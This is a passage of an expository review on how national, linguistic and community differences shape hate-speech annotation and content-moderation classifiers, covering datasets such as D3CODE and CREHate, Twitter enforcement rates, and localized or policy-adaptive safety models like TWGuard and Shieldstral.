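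Regions of a large country can differ in some of the same ways as nations. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* analysed answers from 18,768 people in 60 Russian regions and found that, much as countries do, the regions varied from individualist to collectivist, with differences related to wealth. A rule designed for the average Russian could therefore fit some regions noticeably worse than others.

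### Disagreement about reclaimed slurs

A unit smaller than a country, such as the group a slur targets, might work better. A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves, often as a sign of pride or companionship. Researchers who build hate-speech datasets increasingly recruit annotators from the targeted group, assuming that its members will be able to tell whether a slur is meant as an insult or a greeting.

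Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this assumption with 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. Members of the relevant community judged 100 posts for each of three slurs, the n-word, the f-word (here an insult to gay people) and the b-word. Among other things, they said whether the use was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech. They answered the question about reporting twice, once supposing the post's author belonged to the group and once supposing the author did not.

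The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The agreement score is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce. Averaged over the questions, it was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The highest score on any single question was 0.33, for whether the b-word was derogatory.

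Some annotators understood a post differently. One took a joke about wanting a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Others disagreed about which group a slur belonged to. In an interview, a trans participant said gay men had reclaimed the f-slur and saw themselves as an outsider to the word, although the study had placed trans people and gay men in one community.

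A low alpha doesn't always mean that people disagree much. For the n-word, alpha was −0.06 on whether to report posts by outsiders, but the annotators may have been close to unanimous that outsiders should not use the word. When nearly all the answers are "yes", chance alone would produce about as much agreement, so alpha is low. Suppose each of six annotators wants to report 95 of 100 posts, and no two of them make an exception for the same post. At least five of the six agree about every post, but alpha is about −0.05.

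The study shows that community members disagree, but it had no annotators from outside the communities. We therefore can't tell whether members disagree less than a random group of strangers would, or calculate how much of the variation community membership explains. The study also doesn't separate the effect of community from that of country, since the participants came from several countries and one had grown up in Nigeria.

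People's judgment of a post depends partly on who they think wrote it. Chance and colleagues compared the share of annotators who wanted each post reported with its score from Perspective API, an automated tool that rates abusive text from the words alone and so gives the same score whoever the author is. For posts containing the n-word, the two figures differed by 0.14 on average when annotators imagined an author outside the group the slur targets, and by 0.42 when they imagined a member of that group.

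### Three languages in Singapore

*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (Ferrara, 2026) compares online hate across languages in Singapore, where people discuss the same events and the same minorities in English, Chinese and Malay. Ferrara started with 31 million posts and comments published on Facebook, Reddit and YouTube in 2025 and extracted 1.76 million comments that mentioned one of eleven groups. A language model identified 3,323 of these comments as hateful, then labelled the kind of threat each one attributed to its target, the moral concern it invoked and the emotion it expressed.

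Ferrara measured how much the languages differed using Cramér's V, which is 0 when a characteristic is equally common in every language and 1 when language determines it completely. The languages differed most in the group under attack (0.25), followed by the kind of threat (0.15), and least in the moral concern (0.08) and the emotion (0.07). Hateful comments in English had a wide range of targets, most often Muslims, mainland Chinese people and LGBTQ people. Those in Chinese were mostly about mainland Chinese people and Chinese Singaporeans, and those in Malay were mostly about religion and LGBTQ people. In all three languages the most common moral concern was sanctity, the idea that something is impure or degraded, and nearly every comment expressed contempt.

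This resembles the finding that people in different countries object to everyday behaviour for much the same reasons. But the method could have produced some of the similarity. The model labelled the Chinese and Malay comments from machine translations. Translation usually preserves the name of a group but may lose the moral tone of an insult, so it would tend to make morals look more alike than targets. A human audit of the labels against the original-language comments found only moderate agreement (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Comments chosen to fit one definition of hate are also likely to share an emotion such as contempt. The similarity has limits, since sanctity appeared in 55% of hateful comments in English and 75% in Malay.

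The audit also measures what people write, not what they think a platform should forbid. Its three languages cannot be treated as three ethnic communities, because many Singaporeans of all backgrounds write in English and the data contain no information about the writers.

### Choosing the unit for a local rule

National rules help most when the majority view differs between countries. In the ten-country experiment, letting each national majority choose between hard moderation and something milder for the hateful post would have produced the same rule in every country. National rules are more useful on subjects such as sexual morality, where national averages differ more. Rules are also easier to apply by country than by occupation or ethnic group, because a platform can usually estimate a user's location but not the other two.

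Language matters more for recognising a violation. If the Singapore results hold up, a company could use one definition of degrading speech there but would need separate lists of likely targets and insults for English, Chinese and Malay. It would still have to take the country into account. Some of Chance and colleagues' annotators pointed out that the f-word can mean a cigarette in British and Australian slang, so a filter built for American English would wrongly flag many British posts about smoking.

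For reclaimed slurs, the relevant unit is the community, but it is also the hardest unit to base a rule on. A platform would need to know who belongs, and Chance and colleagues oppose having software guess because that would support surveillance. Even if the platform knew, some members would still want the word removed and others would not.

A national average can almost completely hide a minority's views. If a group makes up 2% of country G and rates the mocking post two points lower than everyone else, it lowers the national average by 0.04 points and accounts for less than 4% of the variation inside the country. Akaliyski and colleagues found that ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explain a negligible amount of variation beyond what nations explain, but small groups could disagree strongly with their compatriots without changing that result. They may not even appear in the data,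 since a group of that size would have supplied about one of the 54 or so ratings behind each society's norm in the 90-society survey.

Migrants are easy to miss for the same reason, and because the surveys of norms recruited mainly students. A Bangladeshi builder in Singapore is unlikely to have been in any of the samples. A company could not make up for this by watching what users there respond to. Ferrara found that hateful comments about migrant workers, mainland Chinese people and Indian professionals drew more engagement than those about religious groups. But engagement counts don't distinguish people who agreed with a comment from those who argued with it, and few people in either group may have been migrants.

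## How national differences enter training labels and classifiers

A company can write one rule for the whole world and still enforce one country's reading of it, because its training labels depend on who the annotators are, what the company asks them and how it combines their answers.

### Who does the labelling

Engineers often can't tell which countries their labels came from. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) list seven earlier datasets of toxic posts, but could identify the annotators' countries for only one.

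The largest attempt to measure whether national differences affect labels is D3CODE, a dataset for which 4,309 people in 21 countries rated 4,554 English social media comments (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, *D3CODE*, 2024). A companion paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), analyses the same ratings. The researchers sorted the countries into eight regions, some of them rough. Singapore, for example, is grouped with India. At least three people from every region rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The researchers favoured comments that had divided earlier annotators or that mentioned religion, gender or sexual orientation, so people probably disagreed more than they would about ordinary posts.

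Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and in a group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). Ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, and age, gender and social status did not account for the differences. The Chinese average was below 0.6, but that sample may be unusual because two-thirds of its participants were between 30 and 50, a much larger share than elsewhere.

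Differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variance in ratings, while country explained 2.9% and region 0.7%. Country and region still matter to a company that hires 500 annotators in Cairo, because averaging their ratings removes individual differences but not the tendencies they share as Egyptians.

The participants also filled in a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of these concerns, care (not hurting others) and purity (avoiding physical and spiritual contamination), statistically explained part of the differences between regions. The effects were small. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity.

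### What the annotators have to decide

Half of the D3CODE participants read a definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity and insults aimed at a person or group. The other half relied on their own idea of what "offensive" means. Regions still differed among participants who read the definition, but the variation was about a fifth smaller, judging by the test statistics Davani and colleagues report. Some of the disagreement between regions was therefore about the meaning of the word, and a clearer instruction could remove that part.

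Lee and colleagues gave annotators a definition of hate speech and told them to consider how people of their nationality would judge each post. This comes closer to measuring a social norm than asking for a private opinion does, but the labels will be wrong wherever annotators misjudge their compatriots.

A platform usually wants neither kind of answer. It wants annotators to apply its written rule, whatever they or their neighbours think of it.

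### How the mix of annotators shifts the errors

Suppose a company wants annotators from two countries, J and K, to label 100 posts. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that annotators from the same country always agree. The company labels each post by majority vote among five annotators.

| Posts | View in J | View in K | Label from 3 J, 2 K | Label from 2 J, 3 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 harmless posts | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
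| 10 threats | violation | violation | violation | violation |
| 10 posts mocking a private person | violation | allowed | violation | allowed |
| 20 jokes about religion | allowed | violation | allowed | violation |

If three of the annotators come from J, the labels match J's view of every post and contradict K's view of 30. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would have an error rate of 0% in J and 30% in K. In K, it would leave up 20 jokes that people there consider violations and remove 10 posts that nobody there objected to. Replacing one annotator from J with one from K would reverse the two error rates.

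The company might not notice. If it tested the classifier on more labels from the same panel, it would measure an error rate of zero.

Real countries are divided, which reduces the effect. Suppose only 70% of people in each country hold the national view of the 30 disputed posts, and an error still means a label that contradicts the country's majority. With three annotators from J and two from K, the expected error rates are 12.5% in J and 17.5% in K. With all five from J, they are 4.9% and 25.1%. Any label on a disputed post contradicts one of the two majorities, so the two rates always add up to 30%, and changing the panel only moves errors from one country to the other.

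A majority vote also discards the number of annotators who objected. Two of the five annotators on the first panel objected to the religious jokes, yet the jokes get the same label as harmless posts. The company could instead train the classifier to predict the share of annotators who object. If we again assume that everyone within a country agrees, a perfect classifier would give threats a score of 1, mocking posts 0.6, jokes 0.4 and harmless posts 0. The errors would then depend on the score at which the company removes a post.

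| Cut-off | What the platform removes | Errors in J | Errors in K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | threats, mocking posts, jokes | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | threats, mocking posts | 0% | 30% |
| 0.7 | threats | 10% | 20% |

At a removal threshold of 0.3, all errors are wrongful removals, while at 0.7 they are all posts that should have been removed. An engineer might choose 0.7 just to be cautious about removals, without knowing that it prevents some errors for K but causes new ones for J.

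Some comments in D3CODE divide regions in this way. In one, the commenter asked whether Americans' growing support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most annotators in each of the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions called the comment offensive, while most in each of the other four regions did not. A classifier would probably flag it if trained on labels from Cairo, but not if trained on labels from London.

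### How much nationality adds to chance

Lee and colleagues' CREHate dataset gives a better idea of how often national panels disagree. It contains 1,580 English posts, each labelled as hate or not by five people in each of five countries: Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the posts came from an older, largely American dataset. The other 600 came from Reddit forums and YouTube news channels in the four countries other than the United States.

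The five national majorities all agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. This makes nationality look more important than it is, because panels of five often disagree by chance. When Lee and colleagues drew pairs of panels at random, ignoring nationality, the two panels agreed on about 81% of posts, only slightly more than the 78.8% average for pairs of national panels. Five random panels would probably all have agreed on only about 60% of posts.

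That estimate assumes that random panels would split four to one and three to two in the same proportions as the national panels did.

Some pairs of countries differed more than the average suggests. Annotators from Australia and the United Kingdom agreed on 83.7% of posts, more than random panels did, while those from Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0%. Lee and colleagues found less agreement between countries that were further apart on an index of cultural distance (a correlation of −0.66). There are only ten pairs, and the four distant ones all include Singapore, so this result depends heavily on that country. Of the other four countries, South Africa is the closest to Singapore on the index, yet its annotators agreed with Singapore's the least. Singapore's annotators also came from a different recruitment service from everyone else's, which could account for some of the gap.

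Classifiers reproduce these differences. When Lee and colleagues trained a separate model on each country's labels, any two models agreed on an average of 82.1% of the test posts, slightly more than the national panels did. GPT-4, which was not trained on these labels, matched the American majority on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean majority on 74.7%. Greater disagreement among Singaporeans does not fully explain this gap, which remained (95% against 87%) on posts where all five annotators from the country agreed. Naming a country in the question made little difference. These results may not apply to the much stronger models that now exist.

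Classifiers don't always match Western judgements best. Scores from Perspective API, an automated tool that rates abusive text, correlated best with D3CODE's majority labels from Latin America and the Arab countries, and worst with those from Oceania and the group that includes China. Davani and colleagues suspect this is because annotators were recruited in poorer countries. If so, the websites that use the tool, which they assume are mainly North American, may partly enforce the judgements of people who live elsewhere.

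### Singaporeans who agree more with Americans

Majority labels hide how much annotators disagree. Cai and Zafarani (2025), in *Seeing Hate Differently*, compared individual annotators in CREHate and found that pairs of Singaporeans agreed less often than pairs of one Singaporean and one American.

The finding that Singaporeans agree more often with Americans than with one another doesn't show that Singapore has American norms. Suppose 60% of Singaporeans and 90% of Americans consider a post hateful. Two random Singaporeans would give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but a Singaporean and an American would do so 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). Singaporeans are divided in this example, and members of a divided group tend to agree more often with a group that leans strongly towards the divided group's more popular answer.

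In D3CODE, people in seven of the eight regions agreed with one another somewhat more than with outsiders. The exception was the region that includes China. Agreement was low everywhere, with no region scoring above 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Cai and Zafarani responded by modelling combinations of characteristics instead of countries. An American Christian man, for instance, belongs to the groups "American", "Christian man", "American Christian" and so on. Their method pools the labels from everyone in each group, giving more weight to labels that set the group apart, and summarises the group's tendencies as a list of numbers. A weighted sum of these lists, which they call a hate subspace, represents one person's view of hate. A classifier combines this sum with the text of a post to predict whether that person would call the post hateful.

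The method predicted 77.4% of individual labels correctly, about one percentage point more than the best alternative. The researchers are unsure whether the model has learned anything about culture. They tested it with a sentence that called a group disgusting. They expected women to be more sensitive when the sentence was about women, and men to be more sensitive when it was about men, but the model predicted higher scores from women in both cases.

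### Norms, knowledge and rating scales

An Australian annotator might label a South African insult as harmless for several reasons. Australians may tolerate such insults, the annotator may never have heard the word, or the annotator may find it nasty but reserve the label "hate" for something worse. Only the first is a difference in norms about content. A company can fix missing knowledge by hiring local annotators, and inconsistent use of a scale by giving clearer examples.

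CREHate provides the best evidence about local knowledge because it records where many of the posts came from. For the South African posts, Australians answered "I don't know" 14% of the time and British annotators 13%, compared with 4% for South Africans. National majorities also agreed less often on posts from the four other countries (76%) than on posts from the older American dataset (80%).

To look for other causes, two of the researchers read 400 posts that annotators from different countries had labeled differently. They most often attributed the disagreement to sarcasm, followed by annotators' personal views on divisive topics. But they inferred these reasons from the posts without asking the annotators, and at first they agreed with each other only moderately.

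D3CODE also let participants say that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose this option for about 6% of comments, and those in sub-Saharan Africa and the group of countries that includes China for about 2%. Some participants probably guessed, or did not realise that they had missed something, since people in Vietnam are unlikely to have understood English comments better than people in Canada. The option therefore cannot reliably distinguish participants who did not understand a comment from those who understood it and found it acceptable.

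Neither D3CODE nor CREHate can properly separate differences in norms from differences in how people use the rating scale. The correction for answering habits that Gelfand and Eriksson used works only when a questionnaire covers many different topics. Every D3CODE rating is about offensiveness, so the same correction would erase any real difference in how strict regions are. CREHate has only two labels, but people can still differ in how readily they apply "hate". In eight of its ten pairs of countries, annotators from one country used the "hate" label significantly more often than those from the other, which could reflect stricter norms or a greater readiness to use the label.

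The way people use rating scales could also explain part of the link between moral values and offensiveness ratings. Someone who tends to pick high ratings will score high on care and also rate comments as more offensive. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same habit should have affected all six moral concerns, and the researchers report a link for only two.

Reversals are more informative because, as with the remedies for harassment, answering habits can't explain them. Annotators from the Arab countries said a comment complaining about transgender athletes was offensive, but not one that mocked Trump supporters for defending a "child predator Christian". Annotators from the Indian region gave the opposite answers. Chance could explain this reversal, however, because as few as three people from each region rated each comment, and Davani and colleagues selected these examples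 for showing the most disagreement between regions.

Cai and Zafarani's model cannot distinguish any of the three causes from the others. It predicts which label a person will choose, and an uninformed annotator may choose the same label as a tolerant one.

### What stayed up on Twitter

Even if everyone agreed on the labels, a platform might enforce the rule better in some places than others. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, using tweets from a single day in September 2022, shortly before Twitter changed owners. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, with separate English samples from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Three annotators labelled each tweet using Twitter's definition of hateful conduct.

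Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Users had deleted some of the other 20% themselves, so Twitter removed less than 20%. Only 8.6% had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. By comparison, 56% of scams and 50% of adult content had gone. Tweets that called for violence against a group were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets.

The table shows results for a random sample of 30,000 tweets in each language. Average precision measures how well the best available detection model ranked tweets by hatefulness. It would be 1 if all the hateful tweets came first, and below 0.01 if the order were random. Annotator agreement again runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

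| Language | Hateful tweets | Gone after five months | Average precision | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 20% | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Turkish | 151 | 23% | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Spanish | 97 | 18% | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Arabic | 76 | 22% | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| German | 74 | 16% | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| English | 58 | 26% | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24% | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9% | 0.21 | 0.38 |

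The study shows that enforcement was weak everywhere, but its samples are too small to establish whether removal rates really differed. The Portuguese rate represents three tweets out of 32. Among the English-speaking countries, rates ranged from 8% in Nigeria to 19% in India, also based on few tweets. The differences between languages were not statistically significant, and the test could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 18 to 26 percentage points.

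Detection performance differed more clearly between languages. The best model for Turkish did worst even though Turkish annotators agreed with one another most, while the Spanish model was among the best even though Spanish annotators agreed least. Human disagreement about what counts as hate therefore cannot be the main reason detection works better in some languages. The proportion of tweets that were hateful cannot explain the Turkish result either, because average precision tends to be higher where hateful tweets are more common, and Turkish had the second-highest proportion.

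The researchers could not find a cut-off in any language that caught most hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, caught much of the hate but raised many false alarms. Models often mistook ordinary swearing for hate or flagged people who quoted a slur to object to it.

The classifiers were more useful for deciding what people should review first. Half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which moderators worked through a list ranked by score, giving priority to tweets that were attracting attention. With the staffing the company reported in 2023, this would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. It would have helped noticeably in English, French and German, but hardly at all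 in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing most of the engagement would have taken about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

Preventing 80% of the engagement in all eight languages would have cost an estimated 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue. The researchers conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because detection is impossible. In their simulation, they optimistically assume that moderators act soon after a tweet appears and recognise every hateful tweet they review, but they also include the cost of three reviewers per tweet, which is probably more than platforms use.

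### Unequal enforcement and unequal fit

If a Turkish user reports an insulting post and it stays up, the platform may have failed to enforce its rule, or the post may comply with a rule that most Turkish users think is too lenient. The user sees the same result either way, but more moderators would help only in the first case.

Tonneau and colleagues measured enforcement. Their annotators applied Twitter's definition, so the results don't show whether people in Turkey or Nigeria would have chosen it. D3CODE and CREHate come closer to measuring whether rules fit local norms, since they record what people in different places consider offensive or hateful, but they don't cover what any platform removed. Davani and colleagues also warn against deriving policy directly from their data, because a group that labels more content as offensive does not necessarily need a different rule.

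Better enforcement can make a poor fit more noticeable. In the example of J and K, a classifier that perfectly reproduced the first panel's labels would still be wrong about 30 of the 100 posts by K's standards. If the platform always enforced those labels, people in K would lose ten mocking posts they consider acceptable, compared with five if it enforced them only half the time.

To measure both problems, a company could ask local annotators whether each post breaks the written rule and whether the rule should prohibit it. Comparing the first answer with what the platform did would show where enforcement failed, and comparing the two answers would show where the rule fits local norms badly.

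## How one classifier can serve populations with different norms

In the example of countries J and K, changing the panel of annotators only moved errors from one country to the other, because each post got the same verdict in both. A company can do better by letting the verdict depend on the country. It has four main ways to do this.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
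| A cut-off for each country | The post | One score, which the company compares with a national cut-off | Countries that rank posts in different orders |
| A model for each locality | The post | A verdict learned from local labels | Other places, and any new rule until someone relabels the data |
| A policy-adaptive classifier | The post and a written local rule | A verdict under that rule | Rules that conflict with the model's earlier training |
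| Separate predictions | The post and the name of a group | The answer that group would probably give | Groups that the data cover thinly |

### A cut-off for each country

Setting a separate cut-off for each country takes the least work. In the J and K example, the shared score ranked mocking posts above religious jokes. This ranking matches J's norms, but people in K object to the jokes and accept the mocking posts. Any cut-off low enough to remove the jokes also removes the mocking posts, so K's error rate cannot fall below 10%.

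National cut-offs therefore work well only if countries rank posts in the same order and differ in how much they tolerate. People in 90 societies ranked everyday behaviours in much the same order. But Egyptians and Vietnamese disagreed about whether a sexual message is worse than a marijuana advertisement, so no pair of cut-offs on a single score can satisfy both.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a model that screens requests to chatbots, has a crude version of an adjustable cut-off. It sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the operator decides whether to treat controversial text as unsafe. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested both settings on Taiwanese text. The strict setting gave better results overall but tripled the rate of false alarms. Of its 21 false alarms, 18 concerned politics, including a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's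 president. The strict setting therefore flags subjects that people in Taiwan discuss every day, while the loose one misses more of the text they consider harmful.

A company could fix this by giving each type of content its own score and its own cut-off in each country. K could then be lenient about mockery and strict about religious jokes. The drawback is that someone has to choose a cut-off for every type of content in every country.

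### A model for one place

Chu and colleagues trained a model for Taiwan by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3, an open model from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe, on about 16,000 Taiwanese examples. The examples came from users' questions to a Taiwanese chatbot and from post titles on PTT, a large Taiwanese forum. Only 7% were unsafe. To get enough unsafe examples, the researchers had a language model rewrite harmless questions into harmful ones and kept those that human annotators judged unsafe.

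They tested the result, TWGuard, on 665 other examples from the same collection. In the table, F1 combines the share of unsafe text a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The last row summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. A perfect model scores 1 on both measures.

| | Llama Guard 3 | TWGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text caught | 56.4% | 94.0% |
| Safe text wrongly flagged | 2.6% | 0.2% |
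| F1 | 0.676 | 0.965 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.654 | 0.970 |

The last row matters most for choosing between designs. Llama Guard often scored harmless Taiwanese text higher than harmful text, so no cut-off would have brought it close to TWGuard.

Much of the improvement seems to come from knowledge of local language. In about 69% of the unsafe examples that Llama Guard missed, the writer phrased an insult or a rumour as a casual question, which is a convention on Taiwanese forums. Others contained Taiwanese Hokkien slang written in Chinese characters chosen for their sound. An annotator from Beijing might miss these too without being any more tolerant of insults. Qwen3Guard's false alarms about politics look more like a difference in norms, or at least in rules.

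TWGuard's scores are probably inflated. The test examples came from the same sources as the training examples, and most of the human-written unsafe text came from the forum PTT, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the forum's style. On ToxicChat, an outside collection of chatbot requests, its F1 was 0.645, still higher than the original Llama Guard's 0.538, so the local training did not make the model worse for other uses.

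The study also had no annotators from a second country. Chu and colleagues suggest that the right label for a text about same-sex marriage may differ between Taiwan and Singapore, where many people also use Mandarin, but they did not test this.

Local models need less data than one might expect. A version of TWGuard trained on only 1,078 examples reached an F1 of 0.956. If that held elsewhere, 57 countries would need about 61,000 labelled examples, which a large company could easily afford. Upkeep would be harder, because whenever the company changed its definition of harassment, it would have to relabel examples and retrain the model in each country. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which also describes a localised model, reduces this problem a little by dividing some categories, such as hate, into two levels of severity. An operator could move the line between the levels without collecting new labels.

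The social network Bluesky has one main moderation service and small local ones for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil, according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026). The local services apply by default to anyone who connects from those countries. They exist to satisfy national legal demands and seem to do very little. The Brazilian service had issued 16 labels, and the Indian and Russian services had issued none.

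### Supplying the local rule

A policy-adaptive classifier needs no retraining when a rule changes, because the company supplies the rule along with the post. This would help with a complaint that *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) records from one moderation practitioner: "we can't have country- or culture-specific policies". But most developers of these models have had differences other than those between countries or cultures in mind. *CoPE* (2025), for example, justifies its small policy-adaptive model by the differences between platforms, such as social media and online tutoring.

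Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe how their classifier works. The input has three parts: an instruction that can include how strict to be, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image itself. The model computes one number for the answer "yes" and another for "no", and converts them into a score:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

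The score is 0.5 when the two numbers are equal, and the classifier flags content that scores higher. An operator could vary both the question and the cut-off by country.

The researchers trained the model on the same text paired with different questions. For a message urging someone to burn down a house, the correct answer was "yes" to a question about violence and "no" to one about a related but different harm, so the model could not succeed by learning that the message was bad in general.

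To test whether Shieldstral could handle new rules, the researchers wrote a separate list of 52 narrow categories and had language models generate pairs of texts. In one pair, one text described a physical attack and the other a kidnapping, and the question was about physical harm. Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is nearly seven times as large and works through the rule step by step before answering, reached 94.1%.

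These are good results, but the test measures whether a model can tell one kind of harm from another. Its categories deliberately differ by type, not severity. Two countries that both prohibit degrading a private individual could still disagree about whether the clip of the man at the funeral does so, and the test includes nothing like that disagreement. The instruction about strictness might help, but in training the strict wording went with some datasets and the lenient wording with others, so the model may have learned to recognize the dataset more than what "lenient" means.

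The tests of other policy-adaptive models have similar gaps. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label under all of them. By this standard, the larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly and the smaller one 43.6%. With five policies and independent errors, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each. The policies all came from one company, so they presumably did not contradict one another the way two countries' rules would.

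OpenAI tested the same models on exam questions in 14 languages. At its highest setting, the larger model answered 85% of the questions correctly in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that the test does not directly measure classification under a policy, though a model that understands exam questions less well in Yoruba may also misread Yoruba posts.

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small NVIDIA model trained to apply the policies it is given and to moderate in 12 languages. On two collections of custom policies, which vary the rule by subject area and by scenario, its F1 was 0.85, compared with 0.83 for the best competitor. The researchers warn that the model may block too much content from some communities and miss harms in dialects that were rare in its training data.

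None of the published results for these three models tests conflicting national rules. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. They paired 62 harmful images with copies edited to remove the harmful detail, and had people label all of them under five policies. The most permissive policy allowed every image, while the strictest prohibited even a kiss. Another allowed sexually suggestive images but prohibited desecrating national symbols. The researchers do not present these policies as any country's law, though one can imagine countries with similar rules.

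The models' decisions depended more on their training than on the policy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, still flagged more than half of the images under the most permissive policy. Its F1 was much higher under the strictest policy, at 0.70, but a program that flagged every image would have scored 0.74, because 59% of the images violated that policy.

Piao and colleagues also tried training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time. After ordinary training on the permissive policy, the model classified every image as acceptable under all five policies. Their own method, which rewards the model for applying whichever policy it receives, raised the average score across the five policies only from 48.7 to 49.4 out of 100. These are small models, and larger ones may be better at following a rule that contradicts their training. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark in which the rules change from test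 to test, instructs models to treat everything as acceptable unless it clearly breaks a supplied rule. A similar instruction may be worth trying where a country's rule is unusually permissive.

It is also unclear whether a written rule can replace local training. When Chu and colleagues tested models on Taiwanese text, gpt-oss-safeguard had the highest false alarm rate, at 7.0%, but they had given it a general safety policy rather than one written for Taiwan. A Taiwanese policy could have explained the forum's rhetorical questions and allowed requests about the president. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its model. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier. A platform could therefore start with a written rule in a country where it has few labels, and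 train a local model once it has collected more.

### Predicting each country's answer

Someone still has to know what people in a country think before writing its rule. The remaining design tries to predict this directly, giving one answer for Brazil and another for Egypt. One example is Cai and Zafarani's method, which predicts individual annotators' labels but needs labels from every group it covers. A company might try to avoid collecting those labels by asking a large language model, which has presumably learned a good deal about social norms from its training text.

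A language model can predict American social norms very accurately. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as reading in church. They had ratings from 555 Americans, who had each judged 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9, and asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating of each scenario. The estimates accounted for 89% of the variance in the actual averages. They were off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer than any participant's own ratings.

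The comparison somewhat favored GPT-4.5, because it was trying to guess the average while the participants were giving their own opinions, so a person with an unusual view counted as inaccurate. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) removed this problem in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. Six language models were still clearly more accurate than the average person.

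The models tend to make the same mistakes. Strimling and colleagues repeated their test with three more models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. All four models rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than Americans did. Three rated reading in church as much less acceptable than Americans did, perhaps because the Americans were thinking of hymn books rather than novels. A company therefore can't treat agreement between several models as strong evidence that they are right.

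Averaging several models' estimates improved them very little. Averaging people's estimates improved them greatly because people's mistakes, though larger than models', are more varied and cancel out. Combining people with models worked best. This suggests adding a small local panel to a model's estimate before adding another model.

All these results concern American norms. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) ran a similar test on the 150 everyday combinations that people had rated in 90 societies. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each combination's average rating in each society. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. For a typical combination, the correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies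 was only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model.

A rough calculation shows how little such estimates would help. Let *q* be the spread of a model's estimates across countries as a share of the real spread, and *r* the correlation between the two. If the model has the world average right, then:

$$\frac{\text{squared error of the national estimates}}{\text{squared error of using the world average everywhere}} = 1 + q^2 - 2qr$$

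For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate of the four at ordering countries, *q* is 0.47 and *r* is 0.33, which gives a ratio of 0.91. Its national estimates would have about 9% less squared error than assuming that every country has the same norm. For Claude Opus 4.6, with an *r* of 0.23, the ratio is 1.00, so there would be no gain. Stretching the estimates until the differences between countries are as large as the real ones (a *q* of 1) would raise Gemini's ratio to 1.34. The models' main problem is that they are poor at identifying which countries are stricter, and stretching the estimates makes those errors larger.

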